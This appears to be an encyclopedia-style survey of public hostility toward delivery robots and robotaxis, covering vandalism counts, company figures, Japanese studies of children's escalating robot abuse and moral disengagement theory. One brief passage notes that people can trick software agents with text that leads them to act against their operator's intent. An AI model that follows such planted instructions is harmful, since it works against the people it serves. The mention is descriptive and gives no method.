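# Public hostility and sabotage against robots, self-driving vehicles and other autonomous agents

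## What public hostility to machines is and how much is recorded

Public hostility to machines is deliberate interference by ordinary people with robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents at work. It ranges from insults and blocked paths to slashed tyres and arson, and often the machine has neither malfunctioned nor hurt anyone. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a small case from downtown Los Angeles. Jag Gonzalez, 28, found a food-delivery robot face down on the pavement, unable to right itself, and set it back on its wheels. Three hours later, he saw an unsteady pedestrian kicking the same robot on another corner. When Gonzalez tried to stop him, the man crouched, looked into the robot's LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again.

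Autonomous agents, such as robots, are machines or programs that perceive their surroundings and act on them without step-by-step human direction. Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry goods along pavements, where most people can kick them. Robotaxis are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver. Autonomous agents also include software that makes bookings, buys things or answers messages for its user, which people can mislead but not physically attack.

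Delivery robots and robotaxis have multiplied quickly. *Americans are unleashing their anger on food-delivery robots* (2026) reports that the delivery-robot maker Serve Robotics had 100 robots at the start of 2025 and has since sent 2,000 to 20 cities. Its competitors Starship Technologies and Coco had about 2,000 and 1,000 respectively. Robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have covered more than 270 million miles without a driver and cover another 4 million every week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

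### Damage, obstruction and trickery

Damage is the form of hostility that reaches the news most easily. People kick robots, spray them with paint and set self-driving cars on fire, as a crowd in Los Angeles did to several Waymos in 2025. Vandalism is the usual word for deliberately damaging or defacing property, whatever the motive.

Obstruction stops a machine from working without damaging it. People stand in front of a robot, park across a robotaxi's path or place a traffic cone in front of its bonnet. Doing this for amusement or out of irritation is a form of griefing, a term from online games for spoiling another player's session. One person can combine obstruction with other acts. A man in Denver has trapped Waymos behind cones and then pelted them with eggs, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026).

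Trickery means manipulating what a machine perceives, for example by covering a camera, holding up a false sign, or writing a message that leads a software agent to do something its operator never intended. An operator can photograph a dent and can usually find a blocked path in a log of delays, but a successful trick may leave only a strange decision by the machine, with no sign that anybody caused it.

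None of this requires remote hacking, in which an intruder breaks into a machine's computers over a network and alters its code or commands. Hacking takes skill and a means of access, but a passer-by needs neither because the machine's body and ordinary inputs are exposed on the street. The distinction is less clear for software agents, whose ordinary input is text that may carry instructions. It still holds, because a person can trick an agent by sending misleading input through an open channel, without bypassing any security as a hacker would.

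Machine faults are also distinct from public hostility. A machine is safely deployed when it works as designed and within its approved conditions, so that any harm in an attack starts with people and not with a fault. Many street incidents do not meet that definition. GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* describes how two delivery robots, one from Serve and one from Coco, shattered glass bus shelters within a week of each other in 2026. That September, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that a cluster of Coco robots had blocked a pavement in the same city. The company said its own deployment error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station.

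Attacks and accidents can be hard to tell apart. A robot lying on its side may have been kicked or may have tipped over on a bad kerb, and unless somebody checks the video, the operator's log will show only that it fell.

### Where definitions of robot abuse differ

Researchers who study how people and robots interact mostly call hostility toward robots "robot abuse". *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of what moves people to protect a mistreated robot, defines it as action by users against robots that resembles aggression between humans. This includes verbal harassment, such as screaming at a robot, physical attacks, such as hitting it or knocking it over, and deliberate destruction. The robot has often done nothing to threaten or provoke anyone.

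*Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024), a paper from Kyoto University, defines robot abuse as persistent blocking of the robot's path, physical violence such as pushing or pulling, and abusive language. Blocking is listed first because it tends to happen first. Stopping once in front of a moving robot to see how it reacts counts as abuse only if it turns into long and persistent hindering.

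These differences would change any count. A teenager who steps in front of a robot once is not an abuser under the Kyoto definition, and probably not under the resemblance test either. A teenager who keeps doing it for ten minutes clearly meets the Kyoto definition, but only arguably passes the resemblance test. Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* describes how someone sprayed "off our streets" on two Starship robots in the English city of Sheffield. This was plainly vandalism, but it has no close parallel in the way people attack one another. The word "users" is awkward too, since most people who kick a delivery robot have never ordered anything from it.

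Some researchers prefer the term "robot bullying" to "robot vandalism". They argue that someone who mainly wanted to ruin a machine would burn it, scratch it or crash its interface, whereas people kick and insult robots much as they would a living victim. This fits the Los Angeles pedestrian, who spoke to the robot before kicking it. It fits attacks on robotaxis poorly, since people have used fire and sharp objects on them. The form of the attack may depend a good deal on whether the machine is small and has eyes.

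A broader proposal replaces the single definition with two questions, whether the attacker is reacting to something the robot did or starting unprovoked, and whether the attacker treats the robot as an object or as a subject with a standpoint of its own. The proposal draws on seven workshops in which 69 university students invented stories of aggression towards robots. The stories showed four patterns: an outburst at an annoying tool, a clash with a companion who gets in the way, the oppression of a faithful tool, and a rebellion against an unfriendly companion. Because the students were imagining, and few people yet know robots at first hand, the scheme describes possible kinds of aggression but not how common each one is. In 2023 Oravec, who studies information technology at the University of Wisconsin at Whitewater, drew a similar distinction from the literature on anti-robot attacks,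 between attacks in which the attacker treats the robot as a personage and those in which the attacker treats it as property.

The most useful definition of robot abuse for counting is a broad one that covers any act toward a robot that would count as aggression if done to a person, including insults and obstruction as well as blows. This definition includes early, low-effort forms of hostility, but it also makes counting harder because hardly anyone records them.

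### How a street machine senses, plans and acts

Delivery robots and self-driving cars repeat much the same loop many times a second. They sense their surroundings with cameras and with instruments that measure distance. Lidar times the return of laser pulses, and ultrasonic sensors do the same with sound. Cars usually carry radar as well. Software combines the readings to locate the machine, often against a stored map, and to label nearby objects such as pedestrians, parked vans and cones. It then predicts where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. The planner, the part of the software that chooses a path, compares possible movements and rejects those that would bring the machine too close to a person or an obstacle. The motors, steering and brakes carry out the chosen movement.

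When the planner finds no acceptable path, the machine slows down or stops. Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the stable state, usually a stop, that a self-driving vehicle enters when it cannot safely continue. Remote assistance may follow: a person elsewhere looks at the situation and sends advice or commands. Some machines lean on people more than their appearance suggests. The Kiwibots that carried meals around the University of California, Berkeley, from 2017 had workers in Colombia supervising them, according to The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?*

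Pedestrians in Philadelphia have kicked several of the robots that began delivering for Uber Eats there. According to The Inquirer (2026), these robots have cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, travel at up to 5 miles an hour, carry up to 55 pounds and run for 12 hours between charges. Such a robot cannot outrun an adult, and it has no arms to push anyone away or get up after a fall. It can detect a person's intentions only through its sensors, and its designers have generally programmed it to wait when the situation is unclear.

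### Counts from Chandler, Berkeley and Chicago

An early count comes from Chandler, a city near Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo began testing its vans in 2017. By the end of 2018, people there had attacked driverless vehicles nearly two dozen times in two years, or about once a month, according to *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*. In October 2018, a man in his twenties came out of a park around noon, slashed a tyre of a Waymo van idling at an intersection and left on foot. Without the number of vans or the miles they drove, we cannot tell whether the risk to a Waymo van in Chandler was high or low.

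The most widely circulated figure is about 1,600 incidents of vandalism in Kiwibot's first 80,000 deliveries, or one for every 50. Wilkins (2026) repeats it and dates both the robots' arrival on the Berkeley campus and the chief executive's remark to 2020, but both are earlier. The earliest source for the number appears to be an article in The Bold Italic, whose writer got it from the chief executive, Felipe Chávez. That article opens with an email in which the company told customers that "Kiwi is no more", and The Spoon's *Updated* (2019), a post on a food-technology news site, dates the email to the start of December 2019. The number therefore describes Berkeley between 2017 and late 2019. It is based only on what Chávez told the reporter, with no published data to support it.

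The count of 1,600 incidents may also reflect unusual conditions in Berkeley. Chávez called the city "a war zone" for robots, and The Spoon listed a large homeless population, strong anti-technology feeling and drunken students among the local hazards. The same article put Kiwi's fleet at 50 robots, which would mean about 32 incidents per robot if the fleet stayed near that size. Most of these must have been tippings, scuffs and other incidents that a robot survives, because a company of that size could hardly have replaced its whole fleet 32 times. Wilkins infers from the $2,500 price of a Kiwibot that the damage adds up quickly, but at that price 1,600 replacements would have cost $4 million, compared with $125,000 for the fleet of 50.

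Chicago has something closer to an official record. Serve and Coco hold permits under a city pilot programme and report incidents to the city. In 2025, according to GovTech, their robots travelled nearly 30,000 miles of pavement in total, and the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents. A couple of the entries look like the work of people. In July someone "recovered" a Coco robot from a canal, though the entry does not explain how it got there, so blaming people involves some inference. In December three Serve robots were reported as "flipped", two while standing still and one while carrying a meal.

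Police files contain scattered cases. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that officers arrested a man in July after a bystander filmed an attack on a robotaxi in East Hollywood. A Denver police report attributes about 30 eggings since September 2026 to the man with the cones. He alone may have carried out more attacks in under three months than everyone who targeted driverless vehicles in Chandler did in two years. A city's count can therefore depend on one persistent person, whose arrest could make local hostility appear to collapse.

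### What the companies disclose

Operators hold the best data, since their machines film most of what happens to them, but they release it in fragments. In Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026), Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve, said that 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries (0.11 per cent) had ended incomplete, a figure that includes falls and trouble with infrastructure as well as human interference. A month earlier he had put completed trips at 99.8 per cent. He told Semafor, in *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), that kicking, riding and defacement cause issues in less than 1 per cent of 100,000 trips.

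These statements are compatible because they measure different things. At most 11 deliveries in Serve's sample of 10,000 failed because of people, but people could have interfered with a much larger share of trips, since the Semafor figure allows for up to 1,000 in 100,000. For example, if the robot that Gonzalez put back on its wheels went on to reach its customer, its operator could record that delivery as a success.

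Ahti Heinla, Starship's chief executive, told Business Insider that thieves had not taken any robots in more than nine million deliveries, and that interference happens too rarely for the company to track it as a major metric. He gave a figure for theft but none for other interference. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, also reported no thefts and called abuse and vandalism "immaterial to the business".

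Rash was comparing damage to the robots with damage to rental scooters. Coco's founders were students in Los Angeles around 2019, when people were kicking over rental scooters and throwing them into trees, and Rash recalled that scooters would "evaporate in a week". A robot costs much more than a scooter, and the founders feared that losses on that scale would make the business impossible. Compared with the losses they feared, even a lot of kicking could count as immaterial.

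Waymo publicises its mileage but appears not to have published a total for attacks on its cars. It has disclosed that cleaning an egged car in Denver costs up to $2,000 and takes the car out of service. At the maximum, cleaning up after thirty eggings would cost $60,000. Denver prosecutors saw no damage, so they doubted that anyone had committed a crime.

Figures for the cost of attacks on delivery robots are less precise. The Philadelphia robots cost about $10,000 each, four times the price of a Kiwibot, so an attack on one of them can cause roughly $10,000 in hardware losses at most. Kashani told Semafor that Serve pays for repairs after people kick or ride its robots, but said the robots can withstand being kicked over and that cleaners remove graffiti at night "unless it looks cool". Neither Serve nor Coco considers the expense significant, and neither has said how much it is.

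### Why the numbers do not compare

| Where the count comes from | What it counts | Events | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* | Attacks on driverless vehicles in Chandler | Nearly 24 | Two years |
| Kiwibot, in The Bold Italic | Deliveries with reported vandalism | About 1,600 | 80,000 deliveries |
| Chicago records, in GovTech | Robots flipped or found in a canal | 4 | Nearly 30,000 miles |
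| Serve, in Business Insider | Incomplete deliveries, any cause | 11 | 10,000 deliveries |
| Serve, in Semafor | Trips with trouble from people | Under 1,000 | 100,000 trips |
| Starship, in Business Insider | Thefts | 0 | Over 9 million deliveries |
| Denver police, in Stumpf | Eggings attributed to one man | About 30 | Under three months |

The Berkeley and Chicago rows can't be compared directly because Berkeley's rate is per delivery and Chicago's is per mile. Four robots in 30,000 miles is one for every 7,500 miles. Converting that to a rate per delivery requires the average delivery distance, which neither company has given for Chicago. If the average were one mile, the Chicago rate would be one in 7,500 deliveries, and Kiwibot's rate of one in 50 would be 150 times as high. The two rates would match only if the average Chicago delivery covered 150 miles.

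Differences in trip length can't plausibly explain that gap, but it doesn't show that people in Chicago are 150 times gentler. Kiwibot's figure seems to include every act the company called vandalism, while Chicago's includes only what two companies considered worth reporting to a city that could end their permits. If someone shoved over a robot in Berkeley and a student set it upright, the incident might well be among the 1,600. A similar incident in Chicago would probably go unrecorded. The two figures also come from different years and from robots of different size and weight.

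Another weakness of counts per city is that they rise with the number of machines. Serve's fleet grew twentyfold in little more than a year. If each robot's risk of attack had stayed the same, and the new robots had worked as much as the old ones, attacks on Serve's robots would have grown twentyfold too. Wilkins suggests that feelings toward delivery robots have, if anything, got worse since the Kiwibot days. That may be true, but showing it would require the number of trips as well as the number of incidents.

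### What the counts leave out

Many attacks are never reported to the police. Serve told Semafor that it does not call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous, whereas Starship reported the Sheffield graffiti to South Yorkshire Police. Differences in police figures between a city with many Serve robots and one with many Starship robots would therefore reflect company policy as much as public behaviour. Prosecutors' decisions also affect the figures. If they decide that the Denver eggings are not crimes, a table of crimes against robotaxis will omit them. Insults and brief obstruction are seldom recorded at all.

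Social media, by contrast, makes attacks look more common than they are, because no one films the thousands of trips on which nothing happens. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a delivery robot and slamming it on the pavement, and the clip, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views. Press accounts reuse the same few clips, so a reader who added up the incidents from several articles could count the same one more than once. For example, a Miami man who tried to throw a robot off a bridge appears in both The Business Times and *Americans are unleashing their anger on food-delivery robots*. Some attackers are also performing for the camera. Wilkins mentions clips of people thrashing a Coco robot, posted by accounts tied to the influencer collective Sigil Kult. According to Oravec, such videos can steer viewers' attention toward particular social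 situations and the effects of automation.

The selection favours drama more than hostility. Business Insider found a growing genre of videos in which people help robots. The man behind Film The Robots LA, an account that mocks robots' blunders and has nearly half a million followers, sometimes sets fallen robots upright. He regards this as a public service, like moving a shopping cart out of the road.

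Companies have reasons to report low totals or keep them private. They need permits from cities and money from investors, and publishing an exact number of attacks might encourage more. Their statements may still be true. The executives are probably right that vandalism does not threaten their businesses, since their fleets keep growing, but only the companies' own video could show whether pedestrians rarely bother the robots.

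No common rule appears to require operators to record hostile acts in the same way, or to publish them alongside trips and miles. Chicago's arrangement comes closest, but it covers only one city, under a pilot that lapses in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. No police force, regulator or research group appears to have published a national count of attacks for 2025 or 2026. The closest recent analysis of police records is Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026), which found that the other driver had fled in 43 of 88 crashes over four years. This is not a measure of hostility, because a driver who leaves the scene of a collision did not necessarily mean to cause it. Experts cited in the article pointed to driver confusion and sudden braking, and Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to such incidents.

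## How curiosity and play turn into violence

The closest observations of how attacks on robots begin come from shopping malls in Japan, where researchers put humanoid robots among the public and recorded what children did to them. Some children started by getting in a robot's way and went on to kick and punch it. Most of these children told interviewers that they had been curious about the robot's reactions or had enjoyed themselves.

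People approach robots for reasons besides getting a service. *What Drives You to Interact?* (2025), a study of a talking robot in a shopping mall, sorts visitors' motives into four types, including "Function", "Experiment" and "Curiosity". Experimenting on a robot means doing something to it, and standing in its way is about the easiest thing to try. Laboratory studies tend to miss this behaviour, according to the same study, because volunteers there are unlikely to ignore or disrupt a robot.

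In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) described an early case from a public demonstration in South Korea. They watched people meet the robots and found that young people reacted with extreme curiosity and, "quite often", with aggression. They called this bullying, which they defined as improper and violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or impede its operation. That definition depends on intention, which an observer can't see. A teenager who shoves a robot to find out whether it will fall looks much like one who shoves it to break it, so someone has to ask them why they did it.

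### What the children did and why

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how researchers in Osaka patrolled a shopping complex with Robovie 2, a remote-controlled humanoid robot. When someone blocked its path, the robot politely asked the person to step aside, and if the person didn't move, it turned and went the other way. Children blocked it on purpose, and some went on to hit and kick it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child pounded its head with a bottle. Using a statistical model, the researchers confirmed that the abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. They then used the model to write a program that steers the robot toward taller people.

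Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged 5 to 9 who had gone as far as physical contact with the robot. In IEEE Spectrum's account, 74 per cent (17 children) described the robot as humanlike and 13 per cent (three) as machinelike. The most common reasons for the abuse were curiosity about how the robot would react and enjoyment. About half the children believed the robot could perceive what they were doing, and half said their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for it.

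So the simplest explanation, that children hit robots because they take them for objects, fails for most of this group. This doesn't show that a humanlike robot attracts abuse, because Nomura's team interviewed only abusers, and the children who left Robovie alone might have called it humanlike just as often. A six-year-old may also struggle to explain a kick to an adult who has just witnessed it. Curiosity is a more respectable excuse than fun, so the children who said they did it for fun are somewhat easier to believe.

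An informal test by the American radio programme Radiolab had suggested that children would be gentler. Its staff asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a talking robot toy, upside down. The children held the doll for a long time but quickly released the hamster. When the Furby protested loudly, they worried about hurting it even though they knew it was a toy. Many of the Osaka children similarly believed that Robovie could be hurt, but they kept hitting it. One obvious difference is that the Radiolab children had an adult in front of them, while the Osaka children were mostly with other children.

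### How one stage leads to the next

Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, traced children's encounters with a robot from first seeing it to leaving it. They first analysed nine children who had seriously abused the robot, using the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a qualitative method for tracing how people reach the same outcome by different routes. From what the nine routes had in common, they derived four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They also found five "social guides", events that push a child into one of these stages.

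A model built from nine severe cases could easily be misleading, because many other children may have experienced the same events and walked away. Yamada and colleagues therefore coded the behaviour of a much larger number of children, including many who had done nothing serious, and tested whether each event was associated with the stage it was supposed to promote.

| Stage | Event that promotes it | Children in the test |
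|---|---|---|
| Approach | Other children are with the robot | 522 visitors to the area in 12 hours |
| Mild abuse | Another child abuses the robot mildly | The same 522 |
| Physical abuse | Another child abuses it physically | The same 522 |
| Severe abuse | Another child joins in, or others encourage the attack | 363 physical abusers in 40 hours |

All five events correlated with the behaviour the model predicted. The last test is the most informative because all 363 children had already attacked the robot physically, so a general willingness to hit robots can't easily explain why some went further than others. The violence could also become routine, with about nine children an hour physically abusing the robot during those 40 hours.

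All five events are things other people do, rather than faults in the robot, grudges against it or traits of the child. Interpreted causally, the model suggests that a child who would never have thought of kicking a robot will do it after watching someone else, and will kick it harder with a partner or an audience.

The tests don't quite establish that children imitate each other's abuse. Nobody randomly assigned children to see a kick or not, and friends who visit a mall together are often alike, so two rough children may each kick a robot without either influencing the other. The robot may also have done something that provoked them both. Imitation still seems the likelier explanation for much of the pattern, because the events match the stages so closely, and mild abuse tends to go with mild abuse and physical abuse with physical abuse. Yamada's team concluded that the best time to intervene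 is when a single child first abuses the robot, because, as Nishiwaki and colleagues report, abuse by many children is very hard to stop.

This evidence comes from one circle of researchers working with children in Japan. Takayuki Kanda co-authored the escalation model, the Osaka observations, the interviews and the Kyoto work on robot anger. The studies are careful, but no other group appears to have repeated the stage-by-stage test elsewhere.

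The stages don't always run in one direction. In a field trial of a robot that handed out leaflets, the researchers noticed that a child who had abused it later helped it. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, in *Qualitative Research of Robot-Helping Behaviors in a Field Trial*, reviewed 72.25 hours of video and found 47 occasions on which the robot dropped a leaflet. Somebody helped on 19 of them. People who had already interacted with the robot went on to help it, whether they had treated it well or badly. The presence of others drew people's attention to the robot, but once a leaflet had fallen, people helped more readily when no one else was around. This fits the escalation model fairly well, since a child may kick the robot because friends are watching and pick up the leaflet after they have gone, without any change in attitude towards robots.

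### When the robot's reply keeps the game going

If a child hits a robot to see what it will do, any reaction is part of the reward. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of why people refuse free gifts from robots, reports that several people stole from Nao, a small humanoid robot, or touched it aggressively. This happened in a public place where nobody knew that an experiment was under way. Nobody treated the human in the same role that way. Nao asked its abusers to stop, with mixed results. The study suggests that the request may even have encouraged some of them, since a robot's protests can be funny. Nao is short, submissive in manner and an unusual sight. Any of these differences from the human might have been enough to invite the abuse, and the study can't determine which did.

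In the same study, several people mistreated the robot, but 388 ignored it, compared with only 17 who ignored the human. Many passers-by may have kept walking because they didn't know how to talk to a robot.

A robot that refuses to play along can also provoke people. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a trial in which a robot with a female-sounding voice answered visitors' questions about a cathedral. Its designers had programmed it to end a conversation when someone repeatedly strayed from the subject. When a group of visitors did so, the robot stopped talking, and one of them called it "a whore". The researchers had expected people to be more polite in a church. This was a single remark, but the situation resembles the later steps of the Japanese model, because a group was already testing the robot and whoever spoke next had an audience.

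### Adults, alcohol and the street at night

Incidents in Philadelphia bear on how far this applies to adults. Uber Eats began delivering meals there in March 2026 with robots made by Avride. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that within about two weeks, a pedestrian had sat on one during a delivery and someone else had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Then, around midnight on a Saturday, someone kicked over a robot at Juniper and Locust Streets on its 18th day in the city. Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley recorded the attack.

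The first kick did not knock the robot down. A second one did, and the attackers then set it back on its wheels, Fox News reported, citing the local station WPVI-TV. Going further when the first kick had too little effect, and then righting the robot, looks much more like the behaviour of the Japanese children than like an attempt to destroy a machine.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. One person did the sitting and another did the writing, in the same incident. The kicking came about two weeks later and has no known link to either of them, so the three acts don't show one person moving through the stages. Behavior could still have escalated across the city, if people who saw the first video felt freer to try something themselves. Both incidents went viral, and watching a clip might affect an adult the way seeing another child's kick affects a child in a mall. Nobody appears to have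 tested this. The reports also don't establish that the singers on the trolley encouraged anyone.

The reports don't establish that the kickers were drunk either, though it was midnight on a Saturday. Yamada and colleagues cite two arrests that provide better evidence on alcohol. In 2015, a drunk 60-year-old man in Kanagawa, Japan, kicked a SoftBank robot in a rage, and in 2017, a drunk man in California knocked over a Knightscope security robot. Alcohol plausibly contributes to attacks on robots, because it weakens restraint in other kinds of aggression. But two arrests can't show how much it contributes, especially since drunk people are easier to catch and newspapers like to report such stories.

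Darkness could also matter because people may be less likely to intervene at night. In Osaka the abuse happened mainly when no adults were near, presumably because an adult might have told the children to stop. A street at midnight has adults on it, but few of them feel responsible for a delivery robot. The Philadelphia service was supposed to close at 10 p.m., so the robot was probably out two hours late, and Uber did not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer why. An operator could find out whether late hours are more dangerous by dividing incidents by trips for each hour of the day. Without trip counts, a midnight kick is weak evidence that they are. The police did not investigate either of the March incidents, so the kickers' motives and sobriety will probably stay unknown.

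There is little research on how groups of adults behave around robots. Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda (2019), in *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction*, observed 2,714 people getting directions from the robot Robovie in a Japanese mall, and noted that researchers seldom study group dynamics around robots in natural settings. These people were using the robot as intended, and there seems to be no study of that size on groups of adults who bother one. Findings about children may not apply to adults, since IEEE Spectrum reports that adults, especially more empathic ones, seem reluctant to abuse robots that respond in a lifelike way. The delivery robots in Philadelphia have eyes that blink and wink, but this evidently did not protect them from abuse.

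Some adults may act out of annoyance rather than play. Lindsay Ouellette, a doctoral student in social psychology at Temple University who works on how robots move among pedestrians, compared annoyance at the robots with annoyance at slow walkers or pedestrians looking at their phones. Ouellette sees this as an old frustration directed at a new target. Someone late for a train could kick a robot without being curious or having an audience, and the stages of the children's model would not describe that behavior.

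### Whether the hostility passes

In response to the Philadelphia incidents, Avride told Fox News that people are curious when robots arrive in a new area and that some "test" them, for instance by stepping in front of them. The company called this "a known and expected phase as people get used to the technology". The robots usually stop and wait until the person leaves, much as driverless cars do, and Avride said that people tend to satisfy their curiosity "within a minute or so".

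Avride's description combines a claim about a single encounter with a claim about a whole city. The first is plausible for most encounters, though a person can still kick a robot twice within a minute. The description also leaves out that one person testing a robot can draw in the next. A child who blocks a robot for thirty seconds and leaves fits the description, but may have shown three others what to do.

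To test the claim about cities, researchers would need to repeatedly count hostile acts against the same kind of robot in the same place over months or years, along with the number of trips or passers-by. No published study appears to have done this. Avride gave no figures in its statement, so its use of "known" seems to be based on the company's own experience.

The existing long-running research measures people's attitudes to robots rather than how often they abuse them. In *Robovie as a Mascot*, Sabelli and Kanda (2016) interviewed and observed visitors to a Japanese mall where researchers had been testing the robot for three years. Visitors tended to regard it as a mascot that entertained children. This friendly attitude gives Avride some support, since three years had evidently not turned the public against Robovie. But a child can be fond of a mascot and still punch it, and because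 the interviews took place over a short period, they can't show whether abuse had gone up or down. In Finland, Niemelä, Arvola and Aaltonen, in *Monitoring the Acceptance of a Social Service Robot in a Shopping Mall*, set out to follow customers' attitudes to a robot for three years because researchers knew so little about what happens when novelty wears off. They used a questionnaire about attitudes, which would not record physical abuse.

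The deployment of DustCart, an autonomous robot that collected household rubbish, seems to have gone smoothly from the start. It served 35 users in the small Italian town of Peccioli from 15 June to 7 August 2010, and Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011) reported that it shared the streets with pedestrians, bicycles and cars without causing any problems. Several of the same researchers had seen young people turn aggressive at the Korean demonstration. If novelty were enough to produce aggression, Peccioli should have had some too, since hardly any town in the world had seen such a service. Some may have occurred, because a report that the robot caused no problems doesn't rule out people mistreating it. But a small town also differs from a big-city street in ways unrelated to novelty, such as neighbours knowing both the robot's users and the local teenagers.

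The older American cases are also inconclusive. Kiwibot's 1,600 incidents in Berkeley are a total for more than two years, with no breakdown by month, so incidents may have fallen steeply or risen steadily over that period. In Chandler, the man who slashed a Waymo's tyre did so the year after the vans arrived. That is late for a first reaction to an unfamiliar machine, but slashing a tyre is also more purposeful than stepping in front of a van.

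Robots can still be new to some people after they have become familiar in a place. If everyone bothered a robot only once, on first meeting it, trouble on a closed campus with the same students every day would fade within weeks and return each autumn with the new intake. In the centre of a large city, tourists and people on a night out would keep meeting the robots for the first time, and incidents might hardly fall. A company that keeps expanding would face a first phase somewhere every month, even if Avride were right about each neighbourhood. Avride said that the vandalism had not changed its plans to expand its service area in Philadelphia.

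How this behaviour changes over time also depends on the motive. Curiosity ought to weaken once people know what the robot does when they block it. The enjoyment that children in Osaka described has no such limit, particularly when friends are watching, and frustration like Ouellette's could grow as more robots crowd the same pavement. Playful testing might therefore fall while angrier acts rise, and a company that counted only total incidents could miss the change.

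Avride is in a better position than any university to find out whether tampering with its robots is a passing phase. Its system alerts a remote operator when someone tampers with a robot or tries to steal it, and its robots worked in Dallas, Austin and Jersey City before they reached Philadelphia. If Avride published the weekly number of these alerts per thousand trips in each city since launch, a passing phase would show up as a falling rate.

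## How people suspend moral restraint toward machines

Many of the children in Osaka attacked Robovie despite believing that they were hurting it. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura explained how people overcome the same scruple about hurting other people. Bandura argued that people normally hold back from cruelty because they expect to blame themselves afterwards. This self-restraint works only when something activates it, and people can switch it off for a particular act or victim while keeping their moral standards. He called this moral disengagement. One of his examples is a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions and maintained that he "wasn't the executioner".

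Bandura was writing about massacres, executions and the arms trade. Researchers have since tested some of his ideas on robots, but his other ideas apply only by analogy.

### Eight mechanisms and a machine target

Three of Bandura's eight mechanisms change how people see the act itself. Moral justification gives a harmful act a worthy purpose. The caption on the Sacramento video, "Protecting the world from AI", presented an attack on a delivery robot as a public service, though the men may have been half joking. Euphemistic labelling gives the act a harmless name. Soldiers say they "waste" people rather than kill them, and someone who blocks a robot for ten minutes can call it a "test", as Avride did. Advantageous comparison sets the act beside a worse one, so that kicking a robot looks mild next to kicking a dog. Bandura thought these three were the most powerful in combination, because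 people who believe they are doing good can feel proud of the harm.

Two more mechanisms obscure who is responsible. In displacement of responsibility, people hold an authority responsible for their own actions, as when a volunteer smashes a robot because a researcher insists on it. In diffusion of responsibility, people spread the blame over a group. Each person in the crowd that set fire to Waymos in Los Angeles could think that others did most of the damage.

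People can also ignore, minimise or disbelieve the consequences. Someone who kicks a delivery robot can easily say that nobody got hurt. The robot presumably wasn't, but the kick affects people elsewhere. Bandura noted that people harm others more easily when they cannot see the suffering, and the attacker hardly ever sees the customer waiting for dinner or the worker who has to fetch the machine.

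The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanisation usually means denying a person human qualities. With robots, researchers use the word for denying qualities that others readily ascribe to them, especially thoughts and feelings. The slur "clanker", borrowed from *Star Wars*, may work this way. Attribution of blame means holding the victim responsible for the attack, as when an attacker says the robot deserved it for being in the way.

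| Mechanism | Status when the target is a machine |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | Tested in part: a story about robots taking jobs did not affect abuse |
| Euphemistic labelling | Extrapolated from research on people |
| Advantageous comparison | Extrapolated |
| Displacement of responsibility | Tested in part: people obeyed orders to harm robots, but nobody compared them with people under no orders |
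| Diffusion of responsibility | Extrapolated, though children's attacks in groups are consistent with it |
| Distortion of consequences | Extrapolated |
| Dehumanisation | Tested, with mixed results |
| Attribution of blame | Tested in part: a malfunction did not make people more aggressive |

Bandura also thought that people disengage gradually. They begin with mild acts that cause them some discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they go on to acts they would once have found abhorrent. Yamada's team found similar stages in children. But the team recorded what the children did and who was with them, not whether they felt guilt, so the results can't show that guilt faded.

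### Whether there is any restraint to switch off

The main difficulty in applying this theory to robots is that moral disengagement requires a moral restraint. If a robot cannot be wronged, a person who kicks one may have no restraint to disengage. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of robot abuse, and one viewer answered, "Sure, you can do whatever you want to it. It's a robot." The belief that the robot feels nothing is probably correct, so it would be odd to accuse this viewer of distorting the consequences.

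Other people feel restraint even though they consider it mistaken. One viewer of the same videos wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) discusses a theory that could account for such answers, in which people quickly and automatically treat a robot as having a mind, then may correct that impression on reflection. On this view, someone could flinch at kicking a robot and then do it after remembering that it is a machine. This is a weaker kind of disengagement than Bandura described, because the person overrules a feeling they already regard as an error rather than a moral standard they accept.

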